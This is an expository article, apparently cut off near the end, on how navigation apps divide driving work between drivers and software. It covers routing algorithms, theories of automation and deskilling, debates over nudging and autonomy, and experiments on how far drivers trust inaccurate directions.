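# Navigation apps as a model for dividing work between people and AI

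## How turn-by-turn guidance divides the work of driving

Turn-by-turn guidance gives a traveller spoken and displayed instructions for following a computed route, one manoeuvre at a time. James Davis and Christopher Schmandt built the first system to do this in real time, Backseat Driver, at the MIT Media Laboratory in 1988. Phone apps such as Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze now do the same job, and drivers have made billions of trips with them. The app plans the route and the driver follows it. People now share other kinds of work with AI on similar terms, so guided driving, which is old, common and well documented, is a useful case to study.

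A driver has a nine o'clock appointment at a clinic across town. She types in the address, so the destination is her decision. The app displays three routes marked 24, 27 and 31 minutes, and she taps the first. Formally she has chosen the route, but the software drew up the list and she has no way to check the 24-minute estimate. She judges for herself when the street is clear and pulls out. A few minutes later a voice announces a right turn in 500 feet. The software has chosen the junction and when to announce it. She judges whether to change lanes now or wait for a van to pass, how much to slow down, and what the cyclist on the inside is about to do. Later a bus hides a street sign and she misses a turn. Within seconds the app displays a new route, two minutes longer, and she takes it. At the clinic she finds a parking space without the app's help.

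### Three levels of driving

Traffic psychologists sort such decisions into three levels. *Driver Distraction Injury Prevention Countermeasures*, a 2009 handbook chapter by Regan, Lee and Young, takes the scheme from a 1985 review by the psychologist J. A. Michon and gives each level a time scale. The strategic level covers planning the journey and choosing the means of transport and the route, over minutes to weeks. Someone already in the car has only the destination and route left to choose, over minutes or hours. The tactical level covers obeying traffic rules, giving way and overtaking, over seconds to minutes. *Driving Difficulties and Adaptive Strategies*, a study of drivers with mild brain injuries, also includes choice of speed and following distance at this level. The operational level covers physical control of the car, over milliseconds to seconds.

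Engineers of automated vehicles use the same division, which appears in SAE J3016, the industry standard on driving automation. As *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) summarises the standard, strategic functions set the destination and general route, tactical functions detect and respond to objects and events, and operational functions steer, accelerate and brake.

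Most automation in cars began with the lower levels of driving. Cruise control takes over speed, lane-keeping takes over some of the steering, and a driverless taxi handles both lower levels while the passenger names the destination. A navigation app takes over part of the top level and leaves the lower levels unchanged. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes strategic tasks as determined by the user, who either performs them directly or sets the objectives for an automated planner. The driver on her way to the clinic sets the objectives. Regan and colleagues reproduce a chart of driving skills that shows the division in more detail. Its entries for a specific trip include judging whether the trip is necessary, seeing how the trip's purpose affects the plan, choosing a route and estimating the driving time. Guidance software takes over the last two.

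The levels also depend on each other. The same chart is based on the idea that success or failure at a higher level changes the demands on the skills below it. For example, a route with an unprotected turn across a fast road gives the driver a tactical problem that a slightly longer route would have avoided, and she may never learn that the longer route existed.

*Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of roles for AI in vehicles. A navigation app fits the role called "Advisor", which offers alerts and suggestions without touching the controls. The label is accurate about steering but a little misleading about choosing the route, because a visitor to a strange city who follows every instruction takes exactly the route the software computed.

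### From satellite fix to spoken instruction

Throughout the trip, the software repeats a cycle that starts with estimating the phone's position. The phone uses satellite signals and, when they drop out, as in tunnels, relies on motion sensors that track changes in speed and heading since the last good fix. *Driving with Context* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the error can reach tens of metres among tall buildings.

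Coordinates do not say which road the car is on, and the step that works this out is map matching. Bi and colleagues start from the usual method, a hidden Markov model, in which the software infers something it cannot observe (the road) from noisy evidence (position and heading). Each nearby road gets a score, the product of three factors:

- Distance. The factor falls off along a bell curve as the road lies further from the estimated position.
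- Heading. If $\Delta\theta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the road's, the factor is proportional to $(1+\cos 2\Delta\theta)/2$ for angles under 90 degrees. A road 10 degrees off gets 0.97, and one 80 degrees off gets 0.03.
- Connection. The factor is 1 for the road the car was just on and for any road directly after it, and it shrinks exponentially with the driving distance to roads further away.

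The software then keeps whichever sequence of roads has the highest combined score.

The formula works poorly when two roads give similar values for its three factors. A ramp leaves a motorway at a small angle, so for the first stretch the values are nearly equal for the ramp and the main road. An elevated road directly above a street is even harder to tell apart from it, since distance and heading can be identical for both. Bi and colleagues added evidence from a front camera, such as lane markings and whether pedestrians or traffic lights are in view. On multilevel roads in Shanghai, their method reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both wrong and missed matches) of 94.6%.

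The next step is predicting travel times. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the system Google deployed for this. The system divides roads into segments averaging 50 to 100 metres and groups about twenty at a time into longer stretches. For each stretch, a neural network predicts the travel time for a car entering now and for one entering 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes from now. Its inputs include live speeds from roughly the past half hour and typical speeds for that time and day, averaged over 17 weeks. The software then adds up the times for the stretches along the route, allowing for when the car will reach each one. If the first stretch takes 12 minutes, the software interpolates between the 10-minute and 20-minute predictions for the second. In cities such as Sydney, the system produced more than 40% fewer badly wrong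 arrival times than its predecessor.

Once every link has a number, the road network is a weighted graph, and finding a route means finding the path with the lowest total. The textbook method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outwards from the start, always extending the partial route with the lowest total so far, until it reaches the destination. Google's graph has about 200 million road segments, too many to search this way for every request, so operators compute shortcuts across the network in advance. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) surveys a family of such methods that lets operators change the weights without redoing all the preparation.

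Travel time alone is a poor guide to the routes drivers choose. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares computed routes with the routes people drove. Worldwide, the fastest route exactly matched the driven one in 39% of cases. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 43%. The researchers then used about 110 million trips to infer the penalties that best explained drivers' choices, and the match rate rose to 50%. An exact match is a strict test, since one different side street counts as a miss. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so the inferred penalties must partly reflect the app's earlier suggestions as well as the drivers' own tastes. The operator defines what counts as a good route and can change that definition for everyone at once, with effects that may only show at the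 scale of a city.

The software then turns the path into a list of manoeuvres and times each announcement by the distance left. A warning 500 feet before the turn gives the driver about 11 seconds at 50 km/h and five and a half at 100 km/h. At the lower speed, a position error of 30 metres shifts the announcement by about two seconds, enough to make a driver take the wrong one of two closely spaced side streets. These announcements operate on the tactical time scale, though the driver still does the tactical work.

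The last step is recovery. When map matching places the car on a road outside the planned path, the software runs the search again from there. *Automated Driving* (Stolz, 2020), a set of lecture slides on planning for driverless cars, also has leaving the route trigger the recalculation. The trigger is the same whether the driver missed the turn or chose not to take it.

### The washed-out bridge

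Suppose a driver wants to go from A to D. The route through B takes 9 minutes (4 to B and 5 more to D), and the route through C takes 12 (6 to C and 6 more to D), so the app picks the route through B. But a flood has washed out the bridge between B and D, and the bridge is still on the map. Only the driver can see that it is gone, which won't happen until they reach it.

Suppose she turns back at B, every road takes the same time in both directions, and U-turns add no time. The app still has a 5-minute route from B to D across the missing bridge, against 16 minutes back through A and C, so it tells her to turn round towards the bridge. At A, it again compares 9 minutes through B with 12 through C, and directs her to B. Even on the road to C, it tells her to go back until she is a minute and a half past A, where both routes take 10.5 minutes. She therefore has to drive against the guidance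 for five and a half minutes before the app directs her through C. (A penalty for U-turns would make it switch sooner.) The whole trip takes 20 minutes, compared with 12 if she had gone through C from the start.

Every step of the cycle worked in this story. The app had the right position, found the fastest route in its data, and rerouted promptly. But one entry in the data was wrong, so each new calculation repeated the error. If the app had removed the link, it would have shown the 16-minute route as soon as she stopped at B.

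How soon the app stops routing people over a closed bridge depends on what information reaches its operator. Drivers can report the closure, but traffic data may be slow to reveal it on a quiet road, because a bridge with no cars on it supplies no live speeds and the averages of past weeks still describe an open bridge. The map can also exclude a road that is open. The Google routing study found a road in Nottingham that the map treated as private because of a gate, although the gate was never shut, and the app had been sending people down a long, narrow detour. The model detected the mistake from the routes drivers took, so this kind of correction depends on some people going against the guidance.

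Three terms describe what can go wrong at B. Reliance is acting on a system's output instead of one's own judgement, and it becomes overreliance when the output is wrong and the person could have noticed. Driving as far as B was reasonable reliance. Steering round a barrier because the line on the screen continues would be overreliance, and bad map data has led to real accidents. A silent failure is a fault in which the system keeps giving confident output with no sign of error, as the app does here by showing a steady arrival time. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided, or never acquiring it, because a system does the task. It matters at B because a driver can only take the way round through C if they know of it or can work it out.

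### Who can overrule whom

Human-factors researchers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which parts of a task go to the person and which to the machine. For an ordinary guided trip in a private car, the division is roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who holds it | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Driver | The app can suggest places; the driver can ignore them |
| What counts as a good route | The app's operator | The driver can change a few settings, such as avoiding tolls, but cannot rewrite the costs |
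| The route | Software | The driver can pick an alternative or leave the route at any junction |
| When to turn | Software names the junction and times the prompt; driver makes the turn | The driver can refuse or delay |
| Gap and speed | Driver | The app cannot intervene |
| Hazards | Driver for what is in view; software for reported trouble further ahead | The driver can disregard an alert; the app cannot brake |
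| Recovery | Driver in the first seconds; software for the new route | The driver can reject the new route; the software can only go on proposing one |

In principle, the driver has a veto almost everywhere and the software has none, but she can use it well only when she has enough information to spot a mistake. She can see that a gap in traffic is too small, but she can't see that a route is poor unless she knows the area or, as at the bridge, the fault is physically in front of her. In practice, then, her power to overrule is strongest at the levels the software leaves alone and weakest on the route itself.

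### Products in 2026

Google has changed several of these rows since late 2025, mostly by adding its AI model, Gemini, to Google Maps. *Google Maps navigation gets a powerful boost with Gemini* (November 2025) introduced directions by landmark, in which the voice can name a restaurant to turn after instead of giving a distance. The software picks landmarks by checking its records of 250 million places against street-level photographs. Landmarks make an instruction easier for the driver to check, because a missing restaurant is easier to notice than a miscounted 500 feet. The same release lets drivers report an accident or flooding by voice, which is how the driver at B might get her bridge off the map. In January 2026, Google extended the conversational assistant beyond the car (*Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling*).

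In March, *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) announced a 3D view that highlights lanes, crosswalks and traffic lights, and notes on the trade-offs of each alternative route, such as a toll for a faster trip. Those notes give the driver back a little of the work in the second row. Daniel, who runs Google Maps, says Maps handles more than 5 million traffic updates a second and 10 million driver reports a day. Neither announcement includes figures on whether drivers miss fewer turns or catch more errors.

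Most consumer navigation apps ignore low clearances and weight limits, so their maps include roads that a tall or heavy lorry cannot use. CCJ's *Google adds large vehicle routing capability for trucking fleets* (2026) reports that haulage firms in the United States can now enter a vehicle's height, weight, length, width, axle count and hazardous cargo, and get a suitable route. The driver sees warnings of upcoming limits on the screen. The service also sends the dispatcher's planned route to the cab unchanged, so the dispatcher may choose both the destination and the route, leaving the driver with the two lower levels of the driving task.

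The top row is changing for private drivers too. *Now even CarPlay users can talk to Gemini during Google Maps navigation* (Schenck, 2026) reports that since October, iPhone users on CarPlay in the United States have been able to ask Gemini for other routes, fuel stops or new destinations while driving. *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) reports that Ask Maps, the app's conversational search, began building itineraries and booking appointments in November. In one of Daniel's examples, a user asks for a cosy place with a table for four at seven, and the app suggests restaurants midway between the friends that also suit the user's vegan diet. If the user accepts the first result, the software has chosen the destination, although the user still made the decision to go out to dinner.

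## Theory: what models of automation predict for this division

Most theories about dividing work between people and machines come from air traffic control, cockpits and process plants, and the oldest predates satellite navigation by decades. Each gives a testable prediction about a driver who steers while software plans the route, but the predictions don't all agree.

### What people and machines each do better

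In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how to divide air traffic control between human operators and equipment. It included 11 short statements about what people and machines each do better, which engineers still cite as the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces it. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that engineers should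 automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Under the 1951 list, route search belongs to the machine because it is repetitive computation. Noticing a cyclist through rain and guessing that he is about to swing out takes pattern perception and judgement, so reading the street is left to the human. This is roughly how the driver and the app divide the work in a guided car.

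Two entries on Fitts's list are now out of date, though. Fitts judged people better than machines at long-term storage, but no driver remembers 200 million road segments. He also judged people better at induction, yet Google's software infers travel times and drivers' preferences from past trips. Fitts and his co-authors expected changes of this kind and wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

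The roboticist Hans Moravec offered a reason why reading the street stayed with people for so long. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He reasoned that animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The first real-time spoken guidance system also dates from 1988, decades before cars could read a street well enough to carry passengers. Driverless taxis now both choose the route and read the street, so Moravec's observation is better read as a rough guide to which abilities machines gain first than as a permanent limit. For a phone app, it predicts that mistakes will cluster where the right answer depends on looking, as with the missing bridge or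 the Nottingham gate that nobody shuts.

Together, Fitts and Moravec predict that overruling the app will help when the driver has seen something, such as a barrier, but will usually lose time when she has only a hunch about traffic three miles ahead. Evidence from other kinds of work supports this. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved performance by 0.46 where people were better than the AI at the task, and reduced it by 0.54 where the AI was better. These figures apply more to route choice, which driver and app can both attempt, than to the whole trip, where each does work the other can't.

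De Winter and Dodou collect objections from the list's many critics, including that it leaves out motivation, learning, individual differences and the chance of passing a task back and forth. Sidney Dekker and David Woods go further and reject the exercise, arguing that handing a job to a computer gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than simply removing an old weakness. De Winter and Dodou reply that no useful theory includes every variable, and that the list captures the main regularity of automation, that machines get the jobs they do better. Both sides can be right about navigation, because the list explains why route search went to software but not what happens to a driver who stops doing it.

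### Stages and levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, start from the critics' point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They ask which stages of the work to automate and how far, rather than simply whether to automate. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They rate the degree of automation on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it before acting. At level 10 it acts without consulting anyone.

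A navigation app gets a different grade at each stage.

| Stage | What happens on a guided trip | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The app collects position, live speeds and reported closures; the driver sees whatever is in view | High for the road network, almost none for the street |
| Analysing | The app predicts travel times and compares routes | High |
| Deciding | The app offers a few routes before departure and one at a time after that | Level 3, then level 4 |
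| Acting | The driver steers, brakes and accelerates | Level 1 |

Only the entry for deciding is doubtful. After a missed turn, the app's new route takes effect unless the driver actively refuses it, even though the app nominally only suggests routes. For a driver who doesn't know the town, this is closer to level 6, with the next junction as the deadline for a veto.

The grade's predictions depend on a trade-off that Wickens (2017) defends in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* as the useful core of the model. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves, but performance after a failure gets worse because the person knows less about what the system was doing and why. This is easy to test in navigation by giving one group of drivers three routes with a reason for each, and another group a single route with no reasons. The second group should set off faster but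 take longer to notice an error in the map.

Researchers dispute how much to trust such predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators of complex systems, agree with another critic, David Kaber, that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in real settings. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks. A laboratory result in favour of the trade-off would therefore need supporting evidence from ordinary roads.

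### The failures that remain

Lisanne Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983), about process control and flight decks, is the classic account of what happens when automation fails. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the parts they don't, along with the duty to step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that this deprives operators of the practice they need to step in. Skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of watching a machine. Operators also have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

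De Winter and Dodou note that Fitts, in his 1951 report, urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. He proposed that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead. Navigation apps do a little of this by checking every few seconds whether the car is on the route, but nobody systematically checks the route itself.

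Bainbridge's argument applies only in part to driving with a navigation app. The driver stops working out where to go, but she still steers and judges gaps, so the argument gives no reason to expect her to get worse at either. The fallback (what the person or system does when the normal arrangement fails) is also easier than in a chemical plant, since she can usually pull over, read the signs or ask someone.

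With those changes, the models predict that months of guided driving should weaken wayfinding but not car handling. A more reliable app should leave its users less prepared for the rare failure, because they get less practice. Bainbridge also observed that the first generation to supervise an automated plant relies on skills it learned through manual operation, which its successors never acquire. Similarly, drivers who learned to find their way before they had an app should differ from drivers who have always had one. In the second group, deskilling would mean failing to learn the skill in the first place, which a study of individual decline would miss.

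### Plans and the street

Bainbridge was concerned with trips on which the plan fails. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked what people do with a good plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that a plan is a resource for action but doesn't determine it. Her example is a canoeist who is about to run a set of rapids and may study the water from above to choose a line between the rocks. Once in the current, the canoeist responds to the water with whatever skill she has. The plan helps by putting her in a good position to use that skill.

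Suchman's main evidence was film of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system detected only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and inferred from those where they were in its procedure. When users misread an instruction but did something the system recognised, it continued as if they had followed the instruction correctly.

"Turn right in 500 feet" is the kind of instruction Suchman had in mind. The driver still has to work out which of two adjacent openings is meant, whether to let a van go first, and what to do if a delivery lorry is blocking the lane. The app has about as little information about its user as the photocopier did, since it can't distinguish a missed turn from one the driver chose not to take.

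If Suchman is right, following directions should take visible work even when the directions are correct. Recordings of ordinary drives should show drivers delaying, reinterpreting and skipping instructions, and many departures from the route should be sensible. Her account would be weakened if drivers mostly carried out instructions as given and departed from them only by mistake. It also fits poorly with the levels scale, which treats acting as something a person either does or doesn't do and leaves out the work of interpreting an instruction.

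### Are guided drivers free?

The theories discussed so far concern performance. Philosophers and lawyers have also argued over whether guidance leaves drivers in charge of their own choices, and much of that argument depends on the same facts about skill.

In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) treats satellite navigation as a model example of a nudge, his term for anything that steers people in a direction while letting them go their own way. The device shows users the best route to a destination they chose and doesn't penalize them for ignoring it. Sunstein argues that because it makes life easier to navigate, a quality he calls navigability, it "does not undermine human agency; it promotes it". He adds that some arrangement of choices is unavoidable. Even a town without navigation apps, for example, has road signs that someone decided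 where to put.

Hebblewhite and Gillett (2020), in *Every step you take, we'll be watching you*, reply that Sunstein considers a single trip and overlooks the effects of following guidance for years. They argue that people who always follow guidance gain route knowledge, a memory of the turns along one path, but little survey knowledge, the map-like understanding of how places relate that makes detours and shortcuts possible. Without survey knowledge, people can't judge a suggested route or come up with another, so they can't properly opt out of the suggestion. Because current apps tie directions to location sharing, users who can't do without the directions can't refuse the tracking either. Hebblewhite and Gillett call the tracking "disclosure nudging" and think it serves companies and governments more than users.

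The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the same essay, Sunstein accepts that autonomy is at risk when those who arrange the choices ignore people's own ends, or when opting out is seriously limited. Hebblewhite and Gillett claim that the device does limit opting out for habitual users, through its effect on their abilities. The remaining conceptual question is whether a difficulty that nobody imposes counts as a limit. Users can refuse the app without penalty, and if refusing is hard after ten years of use, that's because they have become worse at navigating without it.

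How hard it becomes to do without the guidance is an empirical question. If Sunstein is right, long-time users should be able to drop it when it suits them, with little loss. If Hebblewhite and Gillett are right, going without it should take more time and effort the longer people have used it, and heavy users should accept plainly worse routes that lighter users reject. Evidence for Hebblewhite and Gillett's predictions still wouldn't settle the last step of their argument. A receiver can work out its position from satellite signals without sending it to anyone, so combining directions with tracking is a design decision, as they themselves say. They want designers to separate the two and to add landmarks to instructions so that users learn more on the way.

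Even the critics don't consider depending on a device bad in itself. Gillett and Heersmink (2019), in *How navigation systems transform epistemic virtues*, define intellectual autonomy as a balance between thinking entirely for oneself and relying entirely on other sources. By that definition, a driver who follows the app on every trip but turns back at a barrier strikes a good balance.

RealClearBooks' *Navigating Freedom With Cass Sunstein* (2019), an excerpt from a review of a later Sunstein book, raises a different objection. It grants that Waze leaves the destination to the user, but argues that by planning every trip on existing roads, the app entrenches reliance on cars and delays a reckoning with their effect on the climate. The means of transport is also a strategic choice, and a driving app makes it before the user sees any routes.

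### Krakauer's model of competence and reliance

Whether people can stop relying on a tool depends on how skill and reliance affect each other over time. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) models this with a pair of equations. A tool is complementary if users keep the skill when the tool is gone, and competitive if they grow more dependent on it the more they use it. Krakauer's standard example contrasts a map with a satnav.

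The first equation gives the rate at which competence changes:

$$\frac{d\iota}{dt} = r(1-x)(\tau-\iota) - \mu x\,\iota$$

- $\iota$ (iota) is competence, from 0 to 1: how well the person does the task once someone takes the tool away. $d\iota/dt$ is its rate of change over time.
- $x$ is reliance, also from 0 to 1: the share of steps the person hands to the tool.
- $\tau$ (tau) is the tool's transparency, the fraction of its working that a user can reconstruct in her head. It sets a ceiling on competence.
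- $r$ is the rate of learning from steps she does herself.
- $\mu$ (mu) is the rate at which competence decays through steps she hands over.

The first term is learning, which slows as competence nears the ceiling. The second is decay, which is faster when there is more to lose. Hold reliance fixed, and competence settles where the two cancel:

$$\iota^* = \frac{r(1-x)\,\tau}{r(1-x)+\mu x}$$

If learning and decay have equal rates, the denominator reduces to $r$ and competence settles at $(1-x)\tau$. Someone who hands over 90% of the steps to a fully transparent tool ends up with a competence of 0.1. Krakauer's rates are 1.0 for learning and 1.2 for decay, which lowers this to about 0.085.

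So far this is "use it or lose it" with a ceiling. The second equation lets reliance respond to competence:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta a\,\sigma(\iota_c-\iota)(1-x) - \big(\alpha(1-a)+\epsilon\big)x$$

Here $a$ is the tool's availability, from 0 to 1. The function $\sigma$ is S-shaped. It is close to 0 when a person's competence is well above the threshold $\iota_c$ (set at 0.5) and close to 1 when it is well below, so less competent people are more inclined to use the tool. The constant $\beta$ sets how fast people take up the tool, $\alpha$ sets how fast they give it up when it is unavailable, and $\epsilon$ is a small base rate at which they give it up regardless of availability.

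The two equations form a loop, in which low competence raises reliance and high reliance lowers competence. With Krakauer's baseline values, a fully transparent tool and availability of 0.6, there are three points where everything balances:

| Competence | Reliance | What happens after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | The person returns to this point |
| 0.67 | 0.29 | The person slides away towards one of the other points |
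| 0.19 | 0.78 | The person returns to this point |

Suppose two people get this tool on the same day and both use it very little at first. One starts with a competence of 0.9 and gradually rises to 0.99. The other starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.19, with the tool doing most of the work. The gap between them never closes, although they have the same access to the tool for the rest of their lives.

Competence and dependence are both possible outcomes only when availability is between about 0.38 and 0.87. Above that range, the competent state no longer exists, and even a well-trained person becomes dependent. People recover below 0.38 because the dependent state no longer exists. The loss is hard to undo because the dependent state is stable throughout the range, so someone who lost her competence at an availability of 0.9 doesn't get it back by reducing availability to 0.6. An untrained person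 can tolerate availability only up to roughly the lower threshold, which is why Krakauer wants schools to teach a skill before they introduce the tool.

A map and a satnav differ in transparency, $\tau$. A map reader works out a route from the layout she sees, and she can rebuild much of that layout in her head. A satnav hides the computation and gives commands. Krakauer puts the map's transparency at 0.93 and the satnav's at 0.25, and says he estimated both for lack of data. With those values and an availability of 0.6, the equations give the map user two resting points, near 0.90 and 0.18, and the satnav user only one, near 0.05. The satnav user's ceiling of 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.5 at which the tool becomes tempting, so the tool is always tempting to her.

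This conclusion comes partly from the way Krakauer set up the model. When he varies transparency, he caps the person's starting competence at the tool's ceiling, so a taxi driver with twenty years' knowledge of the city starts at 0.25 if her satnav's ceiling is 0.25. Without the cap, if her competence were 0.9, the learning term would be negative and she would lose skill by finding her own way. A real driver who switches off her satnav still learns from finding her way. Krakauer restricts the model to people who always work with tools, but that excludes the many drivers who use guidance only for some trips. His claim that an opaque tool erodes competence "however skilled the user" is therefore closer to an assumption than a finding.

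Availability is also hard to estimate. A phone is within reach on nearly every trip, and so is a road atlas kept in the car, which suggests a value close to 1 for both. But above 0.87 the competent state disappears even for fully transparent tools. To keep the contrast between map and satnav, availability has to mean something more like ease of use, which Krakauer gives no way to measure for either one.

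Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of the model, and the decay term has the best support. He cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which skills declined almost not at all just after training but by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. His fit to those data gives a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. Experiments also support the claim that reliance leads to more reliance, since people who hand over one task become more likely to hand over the next. He cites studies of airline pilots, among other work, for the link between practice and retained skill.

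He says three parts have only correlational support: the existence of two stable states, the divergence within one person between good performance with the tool and poor performance without it, and the "capacity wall". This wall is the task size beyond which a half-learned mental version of the tool does more harm than good. He rates the evidence on transparency as strong, but for satnavs it rests partly on a follow-up of habitual users who had chosen how much to use GPS.

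The two stable states distinguish this model from ordinary "use it or lose it", so they are the part most worth testing. Krakauer proposes raising and then lowering the same people's access to a tool. For a navigation aid, volunteers could get guidance on a growing share of their trips over several months and then on a shrinking share, with regular tests of unaided wayfinding. If skill depends only on current use, each person should score the same when guidance covers 60% of trips on the way down as on the way up. If Krakauer is right, some should score far lower on the way down. The aid would have to be fairly transparent. At availability of 0.6, the equations have a competent state only when transparency is above about 0.89, so for an ordinary satnav his model predicts a steady decline in skill rather than this gap.

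Krakauer also extends the argument to goals. If a user doesn't know exactly what she wants, and the tool is better at settling the goal and as good as she is at the rest of the task, the quickest way to finish is to let the tool settle it. An app that answers a vague request for dinner by picking the restaurant is an example, and it weakens Sunstein's defence, which depends on the user having a preferred destination. Krakauer thinks the handover is hard to reverse because the tool's model is too big for anyone to learn. But his derivation assumes that whoever finishes fastest gets to set the goal, and people often keep a decision because they like making it or don't trust anyone else's taste.

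### When a whole population depends on the tool

Krakauer's main equations describe one person. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members copy each other. The paper is about generative AI and uses satellite navigation as a precedent for skill loss. Each person works either with AI or without it. The benefit of working unaided equals the person's skill, between 0 and 1, while the benefit of working with AI is a fixed $b$ regardless of skill. Skill rises towards 1 while someone works unaided and falls towards 0 while they use AI. People occasionally compare their results with those of a random peer and tend to copy the peer if the peer is doing better.

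If learning and erosion have the same rate $\lambda$, and $A$ is the share of people using AI, mean skill $S$ obeys

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \lambda(1-A-S)$$

and settles at $1-A$. This is Krakauer's first equation with equal rates and full transparency, with people in place of steps. When 90% of a population uses AI, its mean skill ends at 0.1, just as one person's competence does when she hands over 90% of her steps. The average can hide a lot in Lambiotte's case, because a few people may hold nearly all the skill.

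These thresholds concern the tool's benefit, $b$, whereas Krakauer's concern its availability. A population of experts, all with skill 1, takes up AI only when $b$ exceeds 1, which means the tool beats expert work. With Lambiotte's default settings, the population goes back to working without the tool only when $b$ drops below 0.32. Someone who quits sooner starts with almost no skill and earns little until she has relearned it, so meanwhile nobody has a reason to copy her. Between 0.32 and 1, a population that depends on the tool and one that doesn't can both persist. This quantifies the kind of loss Hebblewhite and Gillett had in mind, since people lose nothing by taking up the tool but lose more by leaving it the longer they have used it.

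In this model, the speed of relearning sets the threshold for return. The speed of erosion does not affect that threshold, but faster erosion makes it easier to tip into dependence. In one set of runs, Lambiotte temporarily raised the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. The population always recovered when the increase lasted 15 time units, but never recovered within the simulation when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, the critical period is around four months.

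It also matters who holds the skill. Lambiotte started several populations with 70% adoption and a mean skill of 0.6. Those whose non-users were skilled went back to independent work, while those whose skill was mostly held by AI users became fully dependent. A unit of skill held by a non-user had about three times the influence of a unit held by a user. A survey of average wayfinding ability in a city would not show how skill is divided between these groups.

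Lambiotte did not fit any of this to data. The copying rule suits programming better than driving, because a programmer can see that a colleague finishes sooner, while a driver rarely finds out how long a neighbour's commute took. The benefit also varies from trip to trip. In an unfamiliar city the app does better than almost any driver would unaided, so $b$ is above 1 and using the app is the obvious choice. On streets a driver has known for years, $b$ may be below 1. In that case the model predicts that two equally experienced neighbourhoods could settle into different habits because of what happened when the apps first arrived.

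The two models make different predictions about what designers would achieve by making an app more instructive. Lambiotte expects tools that keep their users engaged to slow the erosion of skill, so the benefit should grow steadily with engagement. In Krakauer's equations, at an availability of 0.6, raising a satnav's transparency from 0.25 to 0.85 lifts the resting point of competence only from about 0.05 to 0.16. At a transparency of about 0.89, a second resting point appears at a competence of about 0.8, but only people who are already skilled can reach it. An experiment could distinguish a gradual improvement from a sudden one by giving similar drivers apps that explain the route in different amounts of detail, then testing them without the app some months later.

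## Experiments on following unreliable directions

Several of the theories predict that people will follow or question an app depending on how well it has worked for them so far. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people wrong directions and recording who follows them. The best-known experiments used early devices, from 1990s traffic simulators to a remote-controlled robot, with error rates that would drive users away from a modern app. More recent experiments add explanations and language models.

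### How much error drivers tolerate

In the mid-1990s, Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz tested 48 Seattle drivers in a simulator that reported traffic. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) gives the full account. Each driver made two trips through Seattle and two through "New City", an invented town with the same road layout rotated 90 degrees. Every route had seven stretches of road. Before entering one, the driver had to ask the system whether traffic there was light or heavy, and then chose which way to go. Drivers began each trip with a $15 bonus and lost half of what was left whenever they ran into heavy traffic.

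All the reports were correct on the first two trips. On the last two, half the drivers got wrong reports for two of the seven stretches (71% accuracy), and the other half got wrong reports for four (43% accuracy). After each stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 100. Trust fell after wrong reports and rose again after correct ones, but it recovered less in the 43% group, the only group in which self-confidence overtook trust.

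The crossover matters because of a theory that people use a system when they trust it more than themselves and otherwise do the task by hand. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), which is about alarm systems, calls this the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis". The Seattle drivers only partly fit this theory. When the reports became unreliable, they asked for more of them (34.8 queries on average, up from 27.3) and kept less of the route they had drawn on paper beforehand (48%, down from 65%). They had no other source of traffic news, so they still depended on the system even if they distrusted it.

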